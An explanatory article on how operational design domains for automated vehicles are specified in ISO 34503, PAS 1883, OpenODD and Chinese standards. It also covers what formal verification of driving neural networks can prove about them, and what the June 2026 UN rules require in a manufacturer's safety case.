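# Operational design domains in driving standards and the formal verification of neural network input regions

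## What is an operational design domain, and what part of it reaches the neural network?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle's driving system should work, such as types of road, weather, light, traffic and speed. For example, a self-driving taxi's domain might be one city district by day, and an automated lorry's might be the motorway between two depots. Manufacturers declare the domain, and regulators approve the vehicle for it. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples, interpret the vehicle's camera images and sometimes steer. Each network receives a long list of numbers rather than a label such as "light fog" or "dual carriageway". Over the past decade, computer scientists have worked out how to prove mathematically that a network behaves acceptably on every list in a region, which is called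 formal verification. How much such a proof can establish about a declared ODD depends on how conditions in the world turn into numbers in the network.

### The driving system and the edge of its domain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis in a specific ODD. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment, excluding the choice of destination: steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level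 3 a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, but works only inside its ODD, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits. Below Level 3 the driver stays responsible throughout. The UN rules on driver assistance, available through EUR-Lex, allow for the possibility that an assistance system may fail to recognise some environmental conditions, but an ADS has no attentive driver to compensate for such a failure.

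One car can carry several ADS features, each with its own ODD. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a feature as an application of an ADS for use within an ODD.

When a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain, for example because the fog thickens or the dual carriageway ends, the response is called the fallback. At Level 3, it starts with a request to the person on board, the fallback user. According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 requires the car to act by itself if that person fails to take over. The car then performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach the minimal risk condition, which the EU defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Some UN drafting uses the term "mitigated risk condition", as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows. The European Commission's strategies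 for a vehicle at its ODD boundary also include milder responses, such as a temporary cut in top speed and remote intervention.

Stopping has its own dangers, particularly on a fast road in fog, so a false alarm about leaving the ODD can put people at risk. The European Commission's 2026 amendment makes a small allowance for this by letting a self-parking car carry on if it only appears to have left its ODD, for instance through a brief error in its estimated position, and then confirms that it is still inside.

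### A lane-keeping feature as an example

Some features drive a car along its lane without changing lanes. A manufacturer might, for example, allow such a feature on dual carriageways, at up to 100 km/h, in daylight or in darkness under street lighting, and in fog only while visibility is at least 150 metres. An ODD typically consists of a handful of named conditions like these, each with permitted values. Each named condition is an ODD attribute, and international standards provide long, organised lists of them.

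Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, shows how to turn such a description into mathematics. Every attribute has a set of possible values, and all combinations of values together make up the operational domain, which is everything a vehicle could meet. A specification is a list of statements about attributes, joined by "and". For the lane-keeping feature it would read:

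$$\text{Spec} = (\text{road} = \text{dual carriageway}) \wedge (\text{speed} \le 100) \wedge (\text{light} \ne \text{unlit darkness}) \wedge (\text{visibility} \ge 150)$$

The ODD is then the set of all combinations for which the specification is true. With four attributes, it is a region in a four-dimensional space. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that most work on the subject represents an ODD as part of an n-dimensional space.

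### From fog to a steering angle

Suppose that visibility is 200 metres, well inside the ODD. By a common meteorological definition, the fog then lets through 5 percent of a light beam over that distance. In uniform fog the loss is exponential, so a lane marking 20 metres ahead keeps about 74 percent of its difference in brightness from the asphalt, and one 60 metres ahead keeps about 41 percent. The fog also scatters daylight towards the lens, which adds a pale haze to the whole scene. A change in visibility therefore affects every part of the scene by an amount that depends on distance.

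The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, worked with small steering networks in a driving simulator, and their highway set-up gives a convenient size. The simulated camera delivers 640 by 480 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 921,600 numbers. Software crops this picture to the road ahead and shrinks it to 84 by 28 pixels. That leaves

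$$84 \times 28 \times 3 = 7{,}056$$

numbers, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright). The network turns them into one number, the steering command, as a fraction of a 70-degree limit. It does this five times a second.

A network's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive, with one dimension for each number in an input. Here it has 7,056 dimensions, where visibility has one, and this is very small for a network. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that image networks often work on spaces of about a million dimensions, whereas the forces on a machine part, for example, span a space small enough to sample thoroughly. Engineers who test a machine part at a grid of loads can trust the physics to behave smoothly between those loads. Sicking and colleagues argue that when a network is trained on sparse samples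 of a huge space, it is hard even to tell which inputs lie between the samples and which lie outside them.

### Why the two descriptions do not line up

Visibility of 200 metres does not pick out an image. It is compatible with a car slightly left of the lane's centre or slightly right of it, with fresh paint or worn paint, with an empty road or a lorry ahead. Write $c$ for a combination of attribute values that the ODD permits, $z$ for everything else that affects the picture, and $g$ for the process by which world and camera produce the input. The inputs that belong to the ODD are

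$$X_{\text{ODD}} = \{\, g(c, z) : c \in \text{ODD},\ z \in Z \,\}$$

where $Z$ holds all the possibilities for everything else. A proof about the ODD would have to cover this set.

Nobody can write the set down, as Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch explain in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023). Engineers think in terms of weather, road features and traffic participants, but the network's data are pixels. The combinations of pixels are practically infinite and impossible to specify in detail, so an ODD can only be a coarse description of the relevant part of the world. In their view, an ODD should guide data collection, and varied real-world recording then brings in the details that no one specified. Shakeri's formal version has the same difficulty. Under what he calls the permissive assumption, an ODD that does not specify an attribute allows all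 its values. The lane-keeping ODD leaves out worn paint, so every degree of wear is inside it.

An input region can be any mathematically described subset of the input space, so one workaround is to choose a larger set that is easy to describe, such as a box that lets each of the 7,056 numbers vary between two limits. A box that contains both a daylight image and a night image of the same place has to be wide. Because the limits apply to each number separately, the box also contains every image that mixes daytime values for some pixels with night-time values for the others, in any pattern. Nearly all of these mixtures look like television static. If each number could take only 256 levels, the input space would hold about 10<sup>16,992</sup> different inputs, and a camera on a road could produce only a vanishingly small fraction of them. Real changes in conditions alter the pixels in a coordinated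 way, sometimes in opposite directions. In the simulator of Ghalan and colleagues, when the sun is below the horizon, the headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels while the rest go darker.

Ghalan and colleagues conclude that a bound over a region large enough to hold a night image "says nothing" about the disturbances that vehicles really meet. Strictly, that is true only when the proof fails, since a successful proof would cover every real image in the region. In practice the proof is likely to fail, because the region contains so many nonsensical inputs that one of them will probably make the network steer wildly. Such a failure leaves open whether any real image would do the same.

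A different mismatch concerns conditions that never enter the picture. For the lane-keeping feature:

| ODD attribute | Permitted values | What one camera image contains of it |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Dual carriageway | Lane markings, perhaps a central barrier; not the road's legal class |
| Speed | Up to 100 km/h | Almost nothing: a sharp still picture looks much the same at any speed |
| Light | Daylight or lit darkness | Brightness, mixed up with the camera's own exposure setting |
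| Fog | Visibility of at least 150 m | Contrast that fades with distance, mixed up with effects such as a dirty lens |

A legal speed limit may appear on a sign for a second and then apply for ten kilometres. A geofence, the boundary on a map within which a feature may operate, is not visible on the road. A proof about a network that takes only images as input cannot cover such attributes, so other parts of the vehicle, such as the map, the positioning system and the speed controller, have to enforce them. In the experiments of Ghalan and colleagues, the network only steers, and a conventional controller holds the speed at 20 mph.

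*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes how aviation designers allocate a product's operating domain to its subsystems, just as they allocate requirements, so that each layer of the design has its own ODD. On that view, the steering network's ODD consists of the conditions that affect its images, for any speed and place that the other components allow. This is the part of the declared domain that formal verification of the network could address.

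### Three meanings of "checkable"

People who want an ODD to be checkable may want different things. For example, a careful measurement could show that true visibility on a dual carriageway has dropped to 140 metres, which is outside the ODD. The network may still steer well at that visibility. If the car's fog sensor reads 10 percent too high, it will report 154 metres and the feature will keep running.

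The **membership check** tests whether a given condition lies inside the ODD. It needs a specification in which every statement is plainly true or false, and an agreed way to measure each attribute. Mistakes are easy to make when writing such a specification. One of Shakeri's examples is a system for motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited", but his formal version tests whether a pedestrian is present, so the two give different results when someone walks on the motorway illegally. The formal version also changes "up to" 60 km/h to "less than" 60, which excludes 60 itself. His illustration is deliberately simple, but real specifications are prone to the same errors. Shakeri also notes that measurement remains largely unstandardised. For fog, someone has to decide where to measure visibility and over how many minutes to average it.

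The **safety check** determines whether the system is safe under every condition in the ODD. A test drive covers one condition at a time, so testing can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many strengths of continuously varying fog. Formal verification starts from a property, which is a precise condition on the network's output, such as "the steering angle stays within one degree of its value in clear air". Techniques such as bound propagation, which pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, can then prove that the property holds at every point of an input region. A region with such a proof is called a verified region. How useful it is for the ODD depends on how much of $X_{\text{ODD}}$ it contains.

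Even a complete proof about the network would not cover the brakes, the map or the other drivers. The proof is therefore only one part of a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the UN's draft rules, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. Ghalan and colleagues likewise say that the results of their method can be part of a safety case but cannot replace one.

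The **run-time check** concerns whether the vehicle can tell, while driving, that it is inside its ODD. It requires evidence about the sensors and the runtime monitor, the component that compares current conditions with the specification. This evidence includes how often the monitor misses an exit from the ODD, how often it raises a false alarm, and how quickly it reacts. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) distinguished detecting that an ODD applies from detecting that it no longer applies. A vehicle may also lack the sensor it needs. Shakeri notes, for example, that many vehicles cannot measure smoke.

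A camera and a second neural network could fill some of these gaps. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) explores using models trained on both images and text to describe driving scenes in the vocabulary of an ODD standard. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* excludes learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs from its own method because such a detector needs its own training and assurance and, where safety is at stake, another ODD.

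## How do standards write down the conditions for automated driving?

Checking whether conditions fall within an ODD requires an agreed list of attributes, a way to measure each one, and rules for combining them into statements. The main international standard for this is ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). National and industry bodies have produced related schemes, which differ on what an ODD should contain and whether people, machines or both should be able to read it.

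### The attribute tree in ISO 34503

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) arranges conditions in a tree with three top-level branches. Scenery elements have a fixed position, so a drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens and closes. Dynamic elements move, and environmental conditions cover the weather, the atmosphere and data connections.

Scenery includes zones, junctions, special structures and the drivable area. The drivable area has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, an edge and a surface. Its types include motorways, slip roads, parking spaces and primary roads such as dual carriageways. Environmental conditions include air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall, airborne particles, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle.

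Manufacturers can stop at any level of this tree, but each entry includes everything beneath it. A manufacturer that lists rainfall without further detail declares that its system can handle every kind of rain. In ISO's example, a system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, so its ODD must go down to that level of detail. Similarly, an ODD that includes a zone, such as a port, includes everything inside that zone except what the definition explicitly excludes.

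ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute. Names for road types vary by region, so anyone who uses the standard's road types must define them. Users may add attributes to the hierarchy if the new ones don't conflict with existing ones and users justify where they place them.

The tree supplies the vocabulary. For the grammar, ISO's definition format provides for statements that include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another. In terms of sets, the natural way to combine them is

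$$\text{ODD} = (I \setminus E) \cap C$$

where $I$ holds all combinations of values that the inclusions allow, $E$ those that an exclusion removes, and $C$ those that satisfy every conditional statement. A port shuttle's ODD might include the port, exclude its rail crossings, and limit speed to 20 km/h in rain. A shuttle doing 25 km/h on a wet quay is then outside its ODD, although the quay, the rain and the speed are each acceptable in some combination.

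An ODD definition can also involve time. ISO mentions a boundary of up to two minutes of heavy rain. A single reading from a rain sensor can't show whether conditions fall within such an ODD, because that depends on how long the rain has lasted.

ISO 34503 states that it does not cover basic test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them. ISO does expect manufacturers to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still inside its operational design domain and forecast an exit early enough to react. But the standard does not specify how accurately a car must measure rain or how quickly it must detect fog. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard in full and still have no evidence that its cars can perform the run-time check.

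### The British original

Most of the tree comes from PAS 1883, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in August 2020. BSI can produce a PAS, or publicly available specification, quickly to meet an immediate need in industry. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) set out the same three top-level branches but left the format of an ODD definition out of scope. ISO added the format and kept one of the British examples but changed the unit, so limits of 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain became 70 and 40 km/h.

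PAS 1883 is more specific than its scope suggests about how to measure the weather. For fog, Khastgir recommends the meteorological optical range, which is the 5 percent definition of visibility from the previous section. Rainfall needs a rate in millimetres per hour, along with the period and area over which it was averaged. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may meet a burst much heavier than the official figure. The optional rain categories go up to cloudbursts of more than 100 mm an hour, so a manufacturer that writes only "rainfall" is accepting those too.

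The annex presents sample ODDs as tables and as text. A table with a yes or no for each attribute is easy to fill in, but Khastgir warns that it may miss dependencies. The text version can add an exception, such as "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]".

Even these short samples contain errors. One allows bends with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m. The intended limit is presumably a curvature below 1/500 per metre, meaning a radius of more than 500 metres. A human reader would probably make that correction without thinking, but software would apply the limit as written, as a radius under two millimetres. In another sample, for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the table permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text permits both with no limit on depth.

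BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to the international standard. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), the new edition explains the grammar further, adds examples and drops the material ISO has replaced. The scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time.

### Schemes for the public, for software and for the whole vehicle

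The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) wrote its 2020 best practice to help developers explain an ODD to public agencies and the public. It was meant for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, not privately owned cars. A fleet operator usually knows where its vehicles will go, so the developer starts by identifying the network of roads or routes, then describes its fixed infrastructure, identifies the operational constraints within it and writes a narrative. A lexicon provides terms for weather, road surfaces, infrastructure, operational constraints, road users, movable roadside objects and connectivity. The narrative suits a robotaxi company that has to explain to a city where it will drive, but it is less suitable for a computer that has to sort a million recorded scenes.

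ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers, designed OpenODD for that second purpose. ASAM (2022) announced the concept in February 2022, and ASAM (2025) lists version 1.0.0, released on 3 April 2025, as the current version, which is free to download. Users can write an ODD in YAML (a plain-text data format), in a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, and can convert between these formats.

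In the concept paper, ASAM treats an ODD as something like a database query that returns every situation inside the domain and no others. Each situation must come out as either in or out, even where the underlying condition is fuzzy. One of the paper's examples is a system that may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. In one of two trial notations, the second part of the rule reads:

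`keep(weather.fog == heavy_fog => speed in [0..40]kph)`

The arrow means "implies", so the line has no effect when there is no heavy fog. The other notation uses keywords such as SUITABLE, UNSUITABLE and EXCEPT WHEN. The draft's version of the rule in this notation seems to be wrong. It declares low speeds suitable "except when" there is heavy fog, which, read literally, bans the speeds that the rule should permit. A formal language doesn't prevent such mistakes, but it makes them easier to detect because software can check the statement against test cases.

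China's GB/T 45312-2025 was published and took effect on 28 February 2025. It covers the operational design condition (ODC), which is broader than the ODD because it includes the state of the vehicle and its occupants. For the lane-keeping feature, an ODC might also require that the driver is wearing a seat belt and that the tyres have enough pressure. ISO covers conditions inside the vehicle only in an informative annex.

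The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025) also connects the written conditions more closely to the car's sensors than ISO does. Each element in an ODC must be named and marked "allowed" or "not allowed", and the driving system must be able to identify it continuously. The system must carry on driving when it recognises an allowed element and respond sensibly to one that is not allowed, either before it starts or while it is driving. Some elements also need a degree, such as how large a pothole or how long a gap in the lane markings may be.

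Under this requirement, a manufacturer whose cars can't detect smoke can't list smoke as a forbidden condition, even if smoke is what makes the camera fail. It would need to list something the car can measure instead, such as visibility.

### Three membership checks

The lane-keeping feature's ODD from the previous section can be written in the "we allow" style of PAS 1883:

> For drivable area type, we allow [dual carriageway].
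> For vehicle speed, we allow [0 to 100 km/h].
> For illumination, we do not allow [darkness without street lighting].
> For fog, we allow [a meteorological optical range of at least 150 m].

Assume that the manufacturer averages the optical range over one minute and adopts the light levels in PAS 1883, which count more than 2,000 lux as day and less than 1 lux as night. Everything between them is "low-ambient" light. Three situations then give these results:

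| Situation | Road type | Speed | Light | Visibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at midday | Dual carriageway | 95 km/h | 8,000 lux | 160 m | Inside |
| Clear midday | Motorway | 90 km/h | 50,000 lux | 10 km | Outside |
| Dusk, street lamps still off | Dual carriageway | 80 km/h | 300 lux | 5 km | Depends on the wording |

ISO's tree lists motorways and primary roads as separate types, so allowing one does not allow the other, even though a motorway also has two carriageways and is if anything easier to drive on. Slip roads are a separate type as well, so the car leaves its ODD whenever it takes an exit.

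At dusk, the light is neither day nor night. The statement above excludes only unlit darkness, so 300 lux is inside the ODD. An unlit road at 3 lux, roughly the light at the end of civil twilight, is also inside. If the manufacturer had instead written "we allow [daylight, darkness with street lighting]", which sounds equivalent in conversation, 300 lux would be outside. A better light sensor could not resolve the difference, because the manufacturer has to decide which sentence it means.

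A related choice is how to treat attributes that the ODD doesn't mention. The four lines, for example, don't mention snow. Permissive mode, which corresponds to Shakeri's permissive assumption, allows anything unmentioned, so the feature may drive over packed snow. Restrictive mode forbids anything unmentioned. ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the general setting and quotes an argument from Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) that if the real world contains a condition missing from the vocabulary, a restrictive ODD clearly excludes it, while a permissive one leaves its status unclear.

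Restrictive mode has its own drawback. The four lines also leave out asphalt, lane markings and other cars, and every dual carriageway has a surface of some kind, so the restrictive version of this ODD, taken literally, contains no real road. One of ASAM's trial notations deals with this by giving every unmentioned attribute a default value. The defaults then define much of the domain, and someone has to choose them as carefully as the explicit limits.

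### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

Shakeri treats the ODD as a subset of the operational domain and objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" in the standards. He argues that the attributes in the taxonomy describe the world, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors or the design.

ISO distinguishes two further sets of conditions. The target operational domain consists of the conditions in the place where the vehicle will work, for instance everything that can happen on a certain ring road in a year. The current operational domain consists of the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. In Shakeri's notation, where $\text{COD}$ is the current combination of values, ODD monitoring means repeatedly evaluating whether

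$$\text{COD} \in \text{ODD}$$

Before deployment, a city or an operator has a different test to run, namely whether the target domain fits inside the ODD:

$$\text{TOD} \subseteq \text{ODD}$$

If the operational design domain (ODD) doesn't cover the whole target domain, the vehicle will sometimes meet conditions it wasn't designed for and will need a fallback. ISO is inconsistent about which domain is larger. It says the target domain will often be larger, but a few lines later it says the ODD can in general be expected to be larger. The first statement fits real deployments, where ISO concedes that no ODD definition will cover every occurrence. The second statement makes sense as a requirement that a city might impose.

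ASAM gives an example that compares the conditions in a city with those a vehicle can handle. The city's list includes dense traffic, fog and snow, and excludes only lorries. The vehicle can handle medium traffic, sun and rain, but not cyclists, so it fails the test on traffic density, cyclists and weather. The city's list also gives a speed of 60 km/h, which is the speed of surrounding traffic, while the vehicle's list gives 50 km/h, which is its own top speed. These figures don't conflict if the vehicle can cope with traffic moving at 60 km/h, but software that compared them because both are labelled "speed" would report a conflict.

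### Conditions that depend on each other

The simplest way to specify an ODD is to give each attribute its own permitted range. With two attributes the result is a rectangle, and with more it is a higher-dimensional box, but many sensible domains don't have this shape.

Another of ASAM's examples combines two ODDs. One allows highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and the other allows urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sunshine or rain. The combined ODD keeps each speed limit with its road type and allows rain only on urban roads. Merging the ranges attribute by attribute would instead permit 130 km/h on an urban road in the rain.

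Speed and visibility depend on each other in a continuous way. Suppose that the lane-keeping car also brakes for obstacles, that it takes one second to react, and that it then slows by 5 metres per second every second. Suppose too that its camera reliably recognises an obstacle at up to half the visibility, a distance at which the fog leaves about 22 percent of the obstacle's contrast. If $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $V$ the visibility in metres, the car can stop in time when

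$$v + \frac{v^2}{10} \le \frac{V}{2}$$

At 100 km/h the car needs 105 metres to stop, so it needs 210 metres of visibility. At the ODD's minimum visibility of 150 metres, the highest safe speed is about 82 km/h. The foggy midday in the table, with a speed of 95 km/h and visibility of 160 metres, passed the membership check because each value lies within its range. But the car would need 96 metres to stop and would recognise an obstacle only 80 metres ahead.

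Independent ranges can't correct this without giving something up. The manufacturer could lower the speed limit to 82 km/h in all weather, or raise the minimum visibility to 210 metres at all speeds. Either change removes the dangerous corner of the rectangle along with many combinations that are perfectly safe. A conditional statement removes less:

$$(\text{visibility} < 210) \Rightarrow (\text{speed} \le 80)$$

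The ODD now consists of two rectangles side by side, one for visibility of at least 210 metres with speeds up to 100 km/h, and one for visibility from 150 to 210 metres with speeds up to 80 km/h. It is still slightly too cautious, because it excludes driving at 90 km/h with 200 metres of visibility, which would be safe. More rectangles would follow the true curve more closely, and a language that accepts formulas could express it exactly. ASAM lists mathematical functions among the requirements for OpenODD.

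Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but his grammar can already express this one. It allows "not" and "and", and "if A then B" is equivalent to "not (A and not B)". The fog rule becomes a ban on one combination:

$$\neg\,(\text{visibility} < 210 \,\wedge\, \text{speed} > 80)$$

His grammar has no way to express duration, so it would need an extension to cover ISO's two minutes of heavy rain. Finding out which dependencies exist is harder. The stopping-distance formula comes from elementary physics, but no comparable formula predicts how low sun and a wet road together affect a neural network that performs well in each condition alone.

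### Can the list of conditions ever be complete?

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, listed the factors they had found relevant to validating automated vehicles and warned that any such list is unlikely to be complete. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* summarises the factors beyond roads and weather, which include traffic laws and social norms, deployment in several countries, and how current the vehicle's infrastructure information is. Koopman and Fratrik also mention temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation, and they want an ODD to state how often the vehicle is likely to encounter things such as toll booths and police stops. When an excerpt was posted on a blog with a request for missing factors, a reader replied that the list should include opportunities for malicious exploitation.

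The standards accept that no vocabulary can be exhaustive. ISO and BSI let users extend their trees, and ASAM distinguishes an exhaustive vocabulary from a description that is complete relative to a given vocabulary, meaning that it settles the status of every attribute in it. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes an ODD as an attempt to convert an open world into a closed one under hopefully explicit assumptions. Some risk remains because those assumptions may be wrong, except perhaps with a design so cautious that the vehicle would hardly be useful.

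This is a particular concern with neural networks, because a network may react to a variation that no engineer would think to list, such as a certain pattern of shadows from a fence. Ryan and McDermid (2024) observe in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that descriptions of an operating domain rest on a human understanding of what varies and what the system's limits will be. A membership check can't include an attribute that nobody has named, whichever mode the ODD uses.

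One approach is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into many smaller "micro-ODDs". *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes this for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for keeping a safe distance from other road users. The formulas can guarantee safety only if their inputs, such as braking strength, stay within known bounds, which may be very wide over a whole ODD. Each micro-ODD would have useful bounds on the relevant quantities and its own worst-case calculation. Outside the whole ODD, the vehicle drives defensively and tries to remain safe.

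Dividing an ODD into micro-ODDs can greatly shorten the stopping distance a car must allow for in good conditions. Consider a car that travels at 72 km/h and reacts within one second. On dry asphalt, where its brakes might decelerate it by at least 6 m/s², it can stop within about 53 metres. On ice, where the minimum deceleration might be only 1 m/s², it needs 220 metres. If a single ODD covers both surfaces, the car must allow for 220 metres even on dry asphalt. With separate micro-ODDs, it needs to do so only on ice. Engineers can also concentrate on the most common conditions and accept very cautious behaviour in rare ones.

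Dividing the ODD also has drawbacks. Ten attributes with three bands each produce 59,049 combinations, so engineers have to merge most of them. The car must also detect which micro-ODD it is in. If it misclassifies ice as a wet road, it will apply a guarantee whose assumptions are false. Under the undivided ODD, it would have kept the longer distance.

Dividing a domain into small pieces makes it easier to extend as experience grows. ISO expects manufacturers to add and remove attributes and values over successive versions, and some researchers compute a domain's boundaries from recorded data instead of choosing them in advance. A manufacturer could start with dry daylight and add light rain once it has the evidence. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can describe everything at the outset, but it works best for conditions that already have a name. If engineers discover after an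 incident that glare from wet asphalt matters, they have to split every micro-ODD that didn't specify glare in two. Earlier test results count towards either half only if the recordings show how much glare there was.

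## What must a manufacturer show about those conditions to get a vehicle approved?

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it, even if the manufacturer has described the ODD exactly as ISO 34503 requires. To get approval, the manufacturer has to persuade the authority that the driving system is safe in the declared conditions. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules agreed on what this safety case should contain.

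### The UN rules of June 2026

The forum, known as WP.29, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come as two instruments that share technical content but differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes GTRs as "non-binding templates". According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each member should start a process to incorporate some or all of a new GTR, and must explain in writing if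 it finds that it can't.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will take effect six months later, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which doesn't fit the treaty procedure.

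The main precedent is UN Regulation No. 157 (2020), on automated lane keeping. Its definition of an ODD, quoted by DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, confines the manufacturer's conditions to "the boundaries fixed by this regulation". Regulators limited the system to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, and to speeds of up to 60 km/h, later raised to 130 km/h. Within those limits they could write specific tests. Regulation 185 covers robotaxis, lorries and motorway features, so no single set of tests would fit. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative telling WP.29 that the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring.

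### Declaring the domain

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer describes each feature's ODD in the safety case. A separate draft guidance document explains how, and includes a passage on dependencies. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed that this passage refer to links between "attributes and their respective values", because dependencies can exist between values as well as between attributes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). For the lane-keeping feature, declaring that speed depends on visibility would be useless to an assessor without the values, such as the 80 km/h limit when visibility is below 210 metres.

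The guidance also distinguishes the ODD from the area of operation, which is where the vehicle actually drives. Suppose a manufacturer wants to take the lane-keeping feature to a second country. If the dual carriageways there fall within the existing ODD, the ODD may not need to change, provided the manufacturer has considered the local conditions. But different traffic laws or driving behaviour would require an amendment to the safety case, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). In a second proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, WMG had pointed out that an ODD does not define traffic behaviour. Drivers in one country may habitually cut in more closely than in another on identical roads in identical weather. A membership check would give the same result in both countries, though the feature may be safe in only one.

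The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, doubts that regulators need to demand more detail than ISO 34503 does. It argues that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define an ODD precisely, because a loose definition requires more validation. That is true if the authority requires evidence for everything the definition allows. But if a manufacturer declares "rainfall" and the authority accepts tests in drizzle, the loose definition covers more roads without adding validation work.

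The guidance won't settle how much detail is enough. According to a proposed clarification that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the guidance adds no requirements, its examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and an authority has to judge each safety case on its merits. Under the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 could adopt the guidance in March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect. "ODD description" is also a listed topic for a second phase of the UN work, whose proposals are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

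### What the car must do at the edge

The vehicle must manage the limits of its ODD safely, stopping if necessary. The details are not yet settled. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for a clarification about features that rely on a fallback user. They want the car to go directly to a mitigated risk condition, rather than hand control to someone unprepared, if too little time remains for that person to take over or if the handover fails. In a separate paper, the United Kingdom asked whether a feature should switch off after leaving its ODD and what the vehicle should record afterwards. GlobalAutoRegs summarizes both papers.

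Regulators also need to know when a feature has driven outside its ODD. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July 2026 the drafters proposed a compromise that replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and applies the test to a feature instead of the whole ADS. Testing by feature matters for a car with several features, because its parking feature may be outside its ODD on a road that is within the ODD of its motorway feature.

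Any such record depends on what the car can measure. In the first section's example, the car with the faulty fog sensor is outside its ODD, but its log would show that it never left. An investigator would need an independent measurement, for example from a weather station near the road, to discover the error.

### The safety case and the checks on it

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. One claim for the lane-keeping feature might be that it stays in its lane in fog down to 150 metres of visibility. To support it, the manufacturer could argue that:

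- the camera finds the lane markings far enough ahead in such fog;
- the steering controller needs no more distance than that at the permitted speeds;
- the runtime monitor starts a handover or a stop before visibility drops below the limit.

Each step needs its own evidence, such as camera recordings on a foggy test track, simulated drives, and measurements of the sensor's error. The claim fails if any step fails, so a perfect steering network wouldn't compensate for a faulty fog sensor.

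UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It similarly lists topics that a safety case has to address and leaves the choice of design and test methods largely to the manufacturer.

Under the UN rules, an authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks. The authority also reviews the safety case for each feature and can run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. The manufacturer's evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After release, the manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical events and report periodically on wider trends.

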